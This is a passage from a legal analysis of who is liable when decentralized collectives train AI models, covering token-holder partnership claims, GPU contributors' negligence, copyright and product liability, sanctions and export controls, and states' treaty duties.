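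The finance cases apply most directly to people who lose money on the token. People who lost money on Covenant AI's subnet tokens when the company left Bittensor could try a claim like Samuels's. They would have to show that the tokens were securities and that the defendants had sold or promoted them. A successful claim would compensate investors but not anyone harmed by the model.

### A vote to fund a dangerous run

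Suppose a subnet with no registered company sells access to its models, and token holders control its treasury by voting. Ana, who lives in California, owns 8% of the tokens, worth $800,000. She campaigns for a model that finds security flaws in software and votes to fund it. Other holders warn that criminals could misuse it, but the subnet publishes the weights without testing them. A criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, which costs the hospital $20 million.

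To collect from Ana, the hospital would have to establish several things:

1. The subnet was a partnership. Its sales and its votes make this fairly easy to argue.
2. Ana was a partner. Her large holding and her campaign resemble the conduct that kept the investment firms in the Lido case.
3. The subnet owed the hospital a duty of care and failed to meet it. The ignored warnings help, but the hospital was never a customer, and its loss was mainly financial.
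4. Publishing the model caused the loss. Ana could reply that the criminal was responsible, or that another public model would have worked as well.

The hospital would also need a court with jurisdiction. That is simple for Ana, who lives in California. It would be harder for partners elsewhere, because a negligence claim under state law normally requires contacts with the particular state. The law behind the Ooki case let Orrick count the DAO's contacts with the whole United States.

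If the hospital won and the subnet had $2 million left, Ana could owe the remaining $18 million, more than 22 times the value of her tokens. She could ask the other partners to contribute, but she might know them only as blockchain accounts. She might be liable even if she had voted against the run. Orrick reasoned that people who vote against a proposal still take part in governing the DAO, and partners can be liable for decisions they opposed.

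Other holders' positions would depend on which definition of membership the court used:

| Token holder | Everyone who holds a token (*Sarcuni*) | Everyone who has voted (the CFTC's complaint) | Those with a meaningful role (*Samuels*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, with 8%, who campaigns and votes | Partner | Member | Probably a partner |
| Someone with 0.01% who votes for the run | Partner | Member | Probably not a partner |
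| A fund with 8% that never takes part | Partner | Not a member | Uncertain; buying tokens was not enough against Robot Ventures |

The *Samuels* approach seems the fairest of the three, because it places the cost on people who could have changed the decision. But it gives large investors a reason to stay silent or hide their identities, even though their involvement might have made the subnet more careful. Registering a company would remove much of that incentive, though the hospital might then recover only the $2 million.

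Partnership law would be most useful against a network without an operator, since there would be no company to sue. But if token holders could vote on what the network trained, those with real influence might be partners, and it would be doubtful that the network lacked an operator. If nobody could vote or change the code, a plaintiff might find no partners to sue. Judge Orrick wrote in the Ooki case that "someone must be responsible", but that case involved people who could control the protocol.

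## What the owners of contributed GPUs are liable for

Token holders can owe money for decisions they helped make. GPU owners usually decide nothing about a training run, but their machines carry it out. No court appears to have ruled on whether supplying a GPU for training makes its owner liable for harm caused by the finished model. The closest cases involve social media companies, internet providers and people who shared films online, and how well those cases apply depends on the type of contributor.

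| Contributor | What it usually knows | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer with a home computer | The project's name and stated purpose | To join or continue, at no cost |
| Paid operator of rented servers | The training code, its assigned text and its own scores | To join or continue, at the cost of lost pay |
| Cloud firm renting out the servers | The customer's account, bills and hardware use, but normally not the code or data | To serve the customer at all |

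None of them can normally change the training data or stop the coordinator from publishing the model.

A firm can have more than one role. Several cloud companies supplied machines directly for Psyche's 2024 test, so they knew which project they were helping. A home user can also be in a cloud firm's position, because Akash, a marketplace for computing power, lets owners of Nvidia RTX 4090 and 5090 graphics cards rent them out to customers whose work they may know nothing about.

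Contributors can find out more about what a model is being trained to do if the work is reinforcement learning, which Nous Research considers ideal for consumer GPUs. The questions and the model's answers pass through the contributor's machine, so someone helping to train a model to write malware could read the malware.

### Negligence

A person suing a contributor for negligence must prove that the contributor owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

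People generally have a duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical injury, but they usually have no duty to stop a stranger from hurting someone. A contributor would argue that the coordinator released the model and a criminal misused it, while the injured person would respond that the contributor helped build it. Much would depend on what the contributor could foresee. Few people could have predicted a particular injury from a general model like Covenant-72B, but injuries would be easier to foresee from a project that advertised a tool for breaking into hospital computers.

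Reasonable care also depends on who the contributor is. A volunteer cannot inspect a trillion tokens of text, but can read the project's description and leave if the project looks dangerous. A court could expect more from an operator with dozens of servers, such as asking whether the coordinator will test the model before releasing it.

Causation is the contributor's best defense. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and one contributor among many is easy to replace. Covenant-72B's training run was designed to have more contributors than it needed in each round, so if one had left, another would probably have taken its place and the model would have been almost the same.

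If every contributor could argue that the model would have existed without them, nobody would count as having caused it to exist. Courts have faced a similar problem when two fires merged and destroyed a house, and either fire alone would have burned it down. Many courts hold both people who started the fires liable, because each was a substantial factor in the loss. But California's standard jury instruction says that a substantial factor must be more than "remote or trivial", which would protect a contributor with a tiny share. Someone who secretly trained the model to misbehave could not use either argument, because replacing that person would have prevented the harm.

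### Aiding and abetting

Someone who knowingly helps another person commit a wrong can share liability for it. The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The family had to show that:

1. The group that received the help committed a wrongful act that injured someone.
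2. The companies were generally aware, when they helped, that they were playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. They knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

Courts judge whether help was substantial by the nature of the wrongful act, the amount and duration of the help, and the helper's presence, state of mind, and relationship with the wrongdoer. Strong evidence of knowledge can make up for weaker evidence of help, and vice versa.

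The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the family on the third point. The companies had given the Islamic State no special treatment, and nobody claimed that it had used their platforms to plan the attack. The Court found no duty requiring a communication service to cut off customers after learning that they were using it for illegal purposes. The claim came under an antiterrorism statute, but the Court relied on general principles that other courts can apply in other kinds of cases.

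This reasoning strongly favors a cloud firm that rents GPUs to everyone on the same terms. A contributor that chose a particular run has a closer relationship with the coordinator. The contributor's best defense is that it helped train a general-purpose model long before a stranger used the model for a crime. Giving an organization general help does not make someone liable for everything it does, and a contributor has even less connection to an unknown user.

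The defense fails if the run has a criminal purpose. The Court drew its test from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who lived with a burglar and handled the paperwork for selling stolen goods. When the burglar killed a man during a break-in, she was liable for the death even though she was not there and had not planned it, because violence was a foreseeable result of the burglaries she was helping with. A contributor that knowingly trained a ransomware tool for a criminal gang could likewise be liable for an attack without knowing the target in advance.

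### Joint enterprise

In a joint enterprise, one member's negligence counts as the negligence of all. American courts usually require an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose, and an equal right to direct the activity.

Paid contributors have a financial interest in the run, unlike volunteers, although pay for work counts for less than a share of profits, as in partnership law. Both groups can argue that they had no right to direct anything. That defense is weaker for contributors who also hold voting tokens, and they might be liable as partners anyway.

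### Copyright in the training text

Copyright is a more immediate risk, because a contributor can infringe without anyone misusing the model. A contributor who downloads and saves a shard (one portion of the training text) makes a copy of it. Converting the words into numbered tokens does not change this if the text can still be recovered. Nous Research designed Psyche so that contributors can either fetch text from a server during training or keep their own copy of the dataset. Those who fetch it have a slightly better defense, because some courts do not count data a computer holds only momentarily as a copy.

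Cases about BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, are the closest comparison. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, which members of a "swarm" download from one another and upload to others. Three appeals court decisions are useful here:

- In *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013), the court explained that downloading a protected file infringes the right to copy it and uploading infringes the right to distribute it. Contributors to Covenant-72B downloaded text but uploaded only changes to the model, so only the first part fits them easily.
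- In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the court held that paying for the internet connection used to share a film was not enough to make someone liable, since other people could have used it. A volunteer in a shared household could make the same argument.
- In *AF Holdings v. Does 1–1058* (2014), the court would not let a company pursue more than a thousand people together just because they had shared the same film, perhaps at different times. Contributors to a training run would find this argument harder to make, because the network records who took part in each round.

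A shard of training text can contain thousands of complete articles, whereas a member of a file-sharing swarm who holds a few pieces of a film may have nothing watchable.

The contributor decided to run the software, and direct infringement does not require knowledge or intent. This weakens any argument that the coordinator made the copy because its software chose the text. Fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying, is a stronger defense. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco accepted it for training language models on books, although one refused to extend it to a permanent library of pirated copies. A contributor's defense may therefore depend on where the coordinator got the text, which the contributor may not know. EU law generally allows copying for data mining unless the copyright owner has opted out, so contributors there depend on the coordinator to respect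 opt-outs.

The damages depend little on how much computing someone contributed. An American court can normally award $750 to $30,000 for each registered work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A contributor whose shard contained 100 such works could therefore owe $75,000 at the ordinary minimum, even if they supplied only a thousandth of the compute.

Companies that only provide equipment or connections have had much better protection against copyright claims since a Supreme Court ruling in March 2026. Record labels had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who shared music, and Cox had closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Court held that a service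 provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

GPU rental has many lawful uses, so a cloud firm should pass this test even if it knows a customer is infringing. Law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, objects that the decision ignores the difference between selling a product and providing a continuing service, which a company can stop once it learns about misuse. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, criticize the majority's definition of intent. Two justices would have kept broader liability for aiding and abetting but found too little evidence that Cox meant to help customers infringe.

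The *Cox* decision does not protect contributors that make copies themselves. It also leaves in place vicarious liability, which applies to someone who can supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. An appeals court had already found that Cox did not profit directly from infringement by charging flat monthly fees, and a cloud firm that charges by the hour could make the same argument. Ochoa expects companies that host files to keep removing files after complaints, because removal protects the companies from other copyright claims. A cloud firm that stores training text would be wise to do the same.

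### Product liability in Europe

A person injured by a defective product in the EU does not have to prove negligence. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The directive applies to products that reach the market after that date, so it does not cover Covenant-72B.

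Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, or loss of personal data files. The hospital in the earlier example could not recover its $20 million, but an injured patient could try to claim for the injury. Someone else's misconduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the harm. But a model is not clearly defective just because it does what a criminal asks.

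It is also uncertain whether a file of weights is a product. The directive treats AI systems as software but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or source code alone. A developer could argue that weights are only information until someone builds them into a program. Even if a court rejected that argument, a paid contributor would be an awkward fit for each of the relevant roles:

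| Role | Why a paid contributor might fit | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the model | It helped develop the model | The coordinator designed the model and put it on the market |
| Manufacturer of a component | Its updates became part of the model, and components can be intangible | It sold computing services, and any defect came from the coordinator's design or instructions |
| Provider of a related service | It supplied a digital service | The finished model works without that service |

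The component argument is the most plausible. The directive exempts a component maker if the defect in the final product came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. The exemption should cover a contributor that ran the coordinator's code on assigned text, but not one that sabotaged its updates. A cloud firm that only rented servers to the contributor is even less likely to fit any of these roles.

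The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, and its preamble says that contributing to such software does not count as putting it on the market. A volunteer who helped a nonprofit train a free model should therefore be safe from liability under the directive. If a company later builds the model into a commercial product, that company, not the original developers, is liable for defects in the model.

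This exclusion is less reliable for a paid contributor. As under the AI Act, giving a model away can still be a commercial activity. Paying a contributor does not by itself make the project commercial, but it makes the whole project harder to describe as noncommercial.

### What contributors agree to

Under Folding@home's *Rules & Policies*, the project and the institutions behind it accept no liability for damaged computers, lost data or anything else that results from participation. Volunteers may run the software only on machines they own or have permission to use, and they can pause it at any time. The rules include no commitment to defend volunteers against lawsuits from other people. This matters little for protein simulations, which are unlikely to hurt anyone, but under similar rules, someone who contributed GPUs to train an AI model would have to pay their own legal costs if sued.

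Prime Intellect, Nous Research and the main Bittensor training projects do not appear to have publicly promised to indemnify contributors, meaning to cover their losses from lawsuits. Nous Research lets Psyche contributors leave at short notice if they find better-paid work, which limits their future involvement but not their liability for work already done. The company's general terms do not list Psyche. INTELLECT-1's sponsors included companies that could have negotiated protection for themselves. A contributor to a permissionless run on Bittensor may have agreed to little more than a software license, and open-source licenses usually disclaim responsibility for losses.

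People who rent out GPUs also risk damage to their own systems. Dispersed's *Node Operator Terms of Service*, which cover a general computing network, warn that customers will have direct access to the operator's computer and network. A contributor who runs a known training program can at least inspect the code first.

The coordinator's indemnity is worth only as much as the coordinator can pay, and it does not stop an injured person from suing the contributor. The European Union's product liability directive forbids contracts that limit an injured person's rights under it. But it lets a company that builds software into a product agree not to recover its losses from a small business that made a defective software component, and a paid contributor could ask for such a promise. The contributor could also operate through a limited company, although the owner would still be liable for personal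 wrongdoing.

### One percent of the compute

Suppose a model injures someone, and a court awards that person $10 million, with $6 million for medical costs and lost income and $4 million for pain and suffering. One contributor supplied 1% of the training compute, and the court has already found it liable.

Under joint and several liability, as with general partners, any one defendant may have to pay the whole award. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its share of the fault. In most California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses but pay only their own share of damages for pain and suffering.

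A court would divide responsibility by fault, which may have little to do with compute. It might assign 1% of the fault to a contributor who supplied 1% of the compute. Or it might assign only 10% to all the contributors together, because the coordinator ignored warnings and a criminal misused the model. If the court then divided that 10% in proportion to compute, the same contributor's share would be 0.1%.

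| Rule | Most it could have to pay with 1% of the fault | With 0.1% of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| California's combination | $6,040,000 | $6,004,000 |
| Proportionate liability | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose a contributor with 1% of the fault pays the full $10 million and seeks the excess from the other defendants, but those who can pay have only 19% of the fault between them. California courts divide the shares of those who cannot pay among those who can, so the contributor would bear one-twentieth of the total, or $500,000, and could claim $9.5 million from the others. It would still have to pay the $10 million first, and might then have to sue defendants in several countries.

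Proportionate liability shifts that problem to the injured person, who could collect only $2 million from the same defendants. Joint liability gives victims a better chance of full payment, but it also encourages them to sue the richest contributor they can find, even if it had little to do with the harm. A cloud firm that openly sponsors a run would be an obvious target, while anonymous contributors who were more at fault might pay nothing.

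## Sanctions and export controls on contributors

A collective can break sanctions or export-control law before its model works or harms anyone, because these laws depend on who takes part in a training run and what they receive. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, organizations and places, while export controls restrict the movement of goods, software and technology. In the United States, different agencies run the two systems.

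| | US sanctions | US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Main agency | Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department |
| Main list | Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Entity List |
| Typical restriction | Almost any dealing with a listed party or an embargoed place | Sending certain items to certain places, users or uses without a license |
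| Whether a violator must know | No | Not always, but several rules about end uses require knowledge |
| Effect of publishing software | Limited | Usually takes the software outside the controls |

A company on the Entity List is not subject to OFAC sanctions unless OFAC has also listed it, so a coordinator has to check both lists.

### Who must obey US sanctions

US persons must comply with US sanctions wherever they are. These are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. Prime Intellect and Nous Research are therefore US persons, and so is a Canadian volunteer while visiting Boston. The Linux Foundation's guide *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) adds that foreigners may also have to comply if a prohibited transaction involves American goods, services or dollars. A foreign coordinator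 can also break the law by causing an American to violate sanctions.

Sanctions cover the parties on the SDN List and any company in which listed parties together own at least 50%. If one listed person owns 30% of a GPU firm and another owns 25%, Americans may not deal with the firm, even if the firm itself is not listed. Other sanctions cover whole countries or regions. GitHub, a code-sharing site, identifies these as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea, and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk. Russia is not under a full embargo, but many Russian companies are on the SDN List.

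Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine someone who did not know that sanctions barred dealing with a contributor. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was the greater of about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties require a willful violation. OFAC considers knowledge and efforts to comply when it sets a fine. It has ten years to bring a case, and a public blockchain would probably still hold the record of every reward throughout that period.

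Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries* quotes Heather Meeker, an open-source lawyer, who thinks smaller companies usually ignore these rules because they lack the resources to analyze them. Ignoring them may be realistic for a hobby project, but a network that pays strangers in tokens looks more like a cryptocurrency company, and OFAC has repeatedly fined such companies.

### Lessons from Linux and GitHub

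Open-source projects have already had to decide how sanctions apply to their contributors. On October 18, 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), announced that the project had dropped several maintainers, who are responsible for particular parts of the code. The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* puts the number at close to a dozen, all with Russian affiliations. Kroah-Hartman cited only "various compliance requirements". According to *Russian Linux kernel maintainers blocked* (Saran, 2024), he said they could return if they provided enough documentation.

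Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, later confirmed that US sanctions were the reason for the removals. Hackread's *Linux Kernel Project Drops Russian Developers* reports that another developer, Geert Uytterhoeven, had called the first explanation vague and feared it would allow abuse. The removed maintainers could still download the kernel like anyone else, but they had lost their official role in developing it. A collective may face the same distinction between publishing a model and letting someone help train it.

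Three months later, the Linux Foundation explained what it thought sanctions allowed. Most US sanctions programs exempt "informational materials", which the foundation believes generally include source code. If an employee of a listed company sends in an unsolicited patch that fixes a general fault, the project can accept the patch and improve it. But the project's developers should not discuss improvements with the employee, ask for new code or sign a contributor agreement, because these could amount to a service or a contract. They should also refuse a patch that makes the listed company's own processor work with Linux.

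This is a cautious reading of the law by an organization with a lot to lose. The Linux Foundation's *Key Points for Developers* acknowledges that OFAC has never clearly explained how sanctions apply to open-source work. Other projects have used the advice anyway. In April 2025, *Update on some maintainers / contributors* (Fertser, 2025) quoted it at length to the developers of OpenBMC, software for managing servers.

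GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that the company had obtained a license from OFAC to offer all its services, free and paid, to individuals and organizations in Iran. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) described the license as important because restrictions on technology had especially harmed activists and dissidents. GitHub still blocks listed parties everywhere and offers nothing in North Korea. In Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, it offers only limited free services for personal communications.

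GitHub's sanctions license is a specific license, which covers only the applicant, so a training project that keeps its code on GitHub could not rely on it to pay an Iranian contributor. A general license covers anyone who meets its terms. In 2022 the Treasury expanded one of these, Iran General License D-2, to support access to the internet, but it mainly covers communication, and pooling GPUs to train a model would be hard to fit under it. A collective that wanted Iranian contributors would probably need its own specific license.

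### Updates, weights and rewards

Suppose an American team coordinates a run like Covenant-72B, and a company on the SDN List joins it to earn tokens.

Accepting the company's updates could itself be a violation. US orders that block a person's assets commonly forbid receiving services from that person as well as providing them. MarcB (2024) made this point during the kernel dispute in *People required to comply*, a reader's comment on a Linux news site. The team could argue that an update is only information, but the exemption for information covers material that already exists. Here the network assigned the text and requested the result, which is closer to commissioning new code than to receiving an unsolicited patch. The team's better argument is that nobody corresponded with the company and the software treated every contributor alike. OFAC does not appear to have addressed either argument.

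Sending out the weights is less risky if the public can already download them, since the company then receives nothing that others can't get. If only contributors receive the weights, so that they can do the next round of work, the transfer looks like part of a working relationship. The validator's scores add to the team's risk because the company can learn from them how useful its work was, which resembles the two-way contact that the Linux Foundation warns against.

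Token rewards are the clearest problem, because paying a sanctioned contributor for services is a standard example of a prohibited transaction, and OFAC applies its rules to digital currency as it does to dollars. An American who holds tokens belonging to a listed company must freeze them and report them to OFAC. Prime Intellect avoided this problem in INTELLECT-1 by paying no rewards, but it still had to be careful about whose work it accepted.

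On Bittensor, software creates the reward and no company sends a payment, so it is harder to say who paid. The recipient is still a listed company. OFAC could argue that an American validator provided a service for the company's benefit by scoring its work, because those scores determine the reward. It could make a similar argument against American keyholders who knew about the payments and could have changed the software. The Tornado Cash ruling does not settle either argument, because it concerned blocking the contracts themselves, not dealing with listed parties through them.

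The case against ordinary contributors is weaker. They download everyone's accepted updates and cannot choose whose to use. Ignorance is no defense under strict liability, but OFAC would first have to show that two contributors who never communicated or paid each other had dealt with each other.

### Where EU sanctions differ

The EU freezes the assets of people on its own lists and forbids making funds or "economic resources" available to them. These rules bind EU citizens and companies anywhere, and anyone doing business in the EU. They clearly cover token rewards. In a comment that is not legal authority, MarcB suggests that even authenticated access to a project's code might count as an economic resource, but notes that the US ban seems broader because it also explicitly covers receiving services. Accepting a listed person's updates without giving anything in return is therefore less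 clearly prohibited in the EU than in the United States.

EU asset-freeze rules also excuse people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking them. But the EU considers who controls a company as well as who owns it, so checking share percentages may not be enough. Since October 2025, the EU has restricted the supply of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia. A German coordinator might therefore have to refuse a Russian company that wanted to train its own model on the network, even if the company was not on a sanctions list.

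### Published models and unfinished ones

Open publication gives more protection under US export controls than under sanctions. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official online text of the regulations, excludes most software and technology from the controls once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from a US national laboratory, confirms that posting on a public website is enough. BIS therefore does not control downloads of the finished INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B models, whoever downloads them.

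Unfinished weights may not qualify for the exclusion for published weights. Letting people abroad download software counts as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. If only contributors can download the weights during training, the coordinator has not yet published them. If the checkpoints that Psyche's contributors upload are public, the exclusion covers those checkpoints but not the versions between them. Covenant-72B's contributors gave the network access to their updates in cloud storage, so the exclusion may apply only if outsiders could also read those files. Pluralis keeps complete models away from contributors and the public, so its unfinished weights would not count as published.

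A second exclusion, which may help open projects, covers software and technology that results from fundamental research "and is intended to be published", according to BIS's copy of the regulation. Fundamental research means work whose results researchers ordinarily share widely, without accepting commercial or security restrictions on publication. Covenant AI could make a good argument that its unfinished weights qualified, since it planned to release the model. The exclusion does not cover controlled software that a company supplies for the research, so confidential training code would need a separate analysis.

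Even if export controls apply, a collective could probably send its weights to most countries without a license. In January 2025, BIS created a control on the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control on November 19, 2026, so model weights no longer have their own export category. Unpublished weights can still require a license if they are going to an embargoed country or a company on the Entity List, or are intended for a prohibited military use.

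### Access to advanced chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for years it treated renting them differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips located in another country, even if it would have needed a license to bring the same chips to China.

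A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes part of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Companies whose parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. The rule also applies when someone changes how chips already abroad are used. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

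The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so the threshold is about 333 B200s. Covenant-72B's accepted contributors used at least 136 B200s on average, or about 4.9 million TPP, which is 41% of the threshold.

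Prime Intellect and Nous have their headquarters in the United States, so contributing to their runs does not count as serving a restricted company. If a Chinese company coordinated a larger run, its treatment would depend largely on whether BIS counted the contributors' machines together. The rule combines "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A network whose nodes keep identical copies of a model resembles this. But a rule about data center operators is hard to apply to a group of independent owners, and a home computer would not ordinarily be called a data center. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could clarify this.

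A Chinese contributor raises a different issue, because it supplies computing power instead of receiving it. It might have needed a license to get its chips. According to Tolomia (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the license requirement for advanced chips also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A license can also restrict who receives models trained on the chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 policy for chip exports to China and Macau. If the buyer is a cloud provider, the applicant must verify that weights trained on the chips will not go to users not listed on the license, unless BIS authorizes it. A provider bound by that condition could hardly join a training run that sends new weights to every node.

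Americans can also need a license to help train a model. BIS (2025) warned that this may apply to any "support" for training done on behalf of a party based in China or another arms-embargoed country, if the person providing it knows that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. There is no minimum amount of computing, so contributing even one GPU could require a license. People also may not deliberately avoid finding out what the model is for. However, knowing that an army could download an open-weight model after release seems well short of knowing that the model is for military intelligence.

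Congress may extend these controls. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026 and was awaiting a Senate vote in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of controlled chips over the internet, whether or not the chips were exported. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that BIS had no power to require a license for training a model this way. BIS's November rule relies on its existing power over chip exports. The bill would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating a foreign coordinator that uses GPUs in the United States.

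### Screening contributors

US sanctions law does not require every project to use the same screening procedure, but because liability is strict, projects in practice need to do some screening. Screening is easiest in a permissioned run. Prime Intellect could check INTELLECT-1's 30 contributors before connecting them, and Nous could do the same for the GPU owners on Psyche's approved list. Neither needed to exclude people because of their nationality, since a Russian programmer in Canada who works for an unlisted company is in a very different position from a listed Russian bank.

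Contributors to Covenant-72B were hard to screen because they were identified only by their blockchain accounts. Pluralis collects more information through Hugging Face accounts, and its limit on connection delays keeps most machines in or near North America. This makes contributors in embargoed countries less likely, but a contributor in North America could still work for a company on a sanctions or export-control list.

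GitHub is an example of partial screening on a site that almost anyone can join. It estimates users' locations from internet addresses and payment history, does not use nationality, and lets people appeal. Even so, someone visiting a sanctioned region can temporarily lose access. A coordinator could combine several measures:

| Step | What it would achieve | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|
| Collect names, locations, employers and owners, then check them against sanctions and export lists | The strongest evidence about who is taking part | Ends anonymous participation and requires the coordinator to protect personal data |
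| Check locations using connection and payment records | Finds many users in embargoed places | Wrongly excludes some people, so somebody must handle appeals |
| Compare reward accounts with the cryptocurrency addresses on the SDN List | Stops payments to known addresses | Very little, but it finds only accounts that OFAC has already identified |
| Hold rewards until the checks are complete | Reduces the risk of an illegal payment | Delays pay and gives someone power to withhold it |
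| Publish checkpoints during training | Strengthens the argument that export controls do not apply | Gives up control of the unfinished model and does not make payments lawful |
| Apply for a specific license | Allows the services or payments that the license names | Takes time and requires an identifiable applicant |

A coordinator could also screen the people who train a model and then publish the model for everyone, so that people in embargoed places could use it but not help train it.

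A permissionless network could fairly easily check reward accounts automatically. Checking names and owners would require someone to review documents and refuse people, which would make the run at least partly permissioned. In a network without an operator, nobody would have that job, but every American participant would still have to obey US law. Large American cloud firms might stay out because they could not find out who else was contributing or receiving rewards.

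## Whether a state can commit on a collective's behalf

A treaty binds the states that join it but usually places no direct duties on the companies and people inside them, so a government that accepts a limit on AI training still has to write the limit into domestic law. If the United States agreed with China to keep training runs below a certain size and a coordinator in San Francisco exceeded the limit, the coordinator would have broken the American statute that enacted it. Whether the United States had also broken the treaty would depend on the treaty's terms.

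| Promise | What the state undertakes | What it needs in order to keep its word |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | It will not train models above the limit itself. | Control over its own agencies and anyone working for them |
| Policing | It will forbid such training under its jurisdiction and try to stop it. | Laws, inspectors and courts |
| Guarantee | Nobody anywhere will train such a model. | Power over every part of every run |

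A state can keep a promise to police a collective within its own territory by shutting down the nodes there. Guaranteeing what the collective does would require power over all of it. But a worried government would want the guarantee, because a dangerous model is no safer if it was trained abroad.

A promise to police training is still demanding. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith and bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. The United States has not joined the convention, but it accepts most of its rules as customary law. If the United States promised to police training and Congress passed no statute to carry out the promise, the country would be in breach.

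### When a private run counts as the state's own

A state that has promised only to abstain needs to know whose conduct counts as its own. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works for the United Nations, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Anything a ministry or an army does is automatically the state's conduct. Three articles extend this to outsiders:

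- Article 5 covers people and organizations that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company running a prison. Training a model is not normally a governmental power, so this would rarely apply to a coordinator.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A team that a government hired to train a particular model would fit.
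- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, because Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to keep it going.

The hardest cases are those in which a state supports a group without instructing it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States was not responsible for the contra rebels' abuses, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses happened. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later adopted a looser test of "overall control" for organized armed groups, but the ICJ kept its stricter test in 2007.

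Under that test, a government could give a coordinator money and GPUs without becoming responsible for the run, provided the coordinator made the decisions. Using or praising the finished model would probably not count as adopting the training either. The test is fair to governments that support open research in general, but a dishonest government could exploit it by promising to abstain, then paying for a sympathetic private network and leaving the details to the network's engineers. If contributors were identified only by blockchain accounts, other countries might not notice that some nodes belonged to an army laboratory. The laboratory's work would be the state's own conduct, but someone would have to prove where it came from.

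### What a state must try to stop

International law already gives states a limited duty to police their territory. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid them, but in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court concluded that Albania knew about the mines because it had watched the strait closely, and nobody could have laid them without its lookouts noticing. Control of the territory would not have been enough by itself to prove that Albania knew.

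Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. It requires reasonable efforts but not success, and how much a state must do depends on what it knows and can do. A state can breach such a duty even when the harmful conduct was not its own. In its 2007 ruling, the court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its treaty duty to try to prevent it, given its influence over the forces responsible.

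Applying the duty to a collective raises three difficulties:

- Training a general-purpose model does not violate any state's rights. A run whose purpose was to build a tool for attacking another country's hospitals would be a much stronger case.
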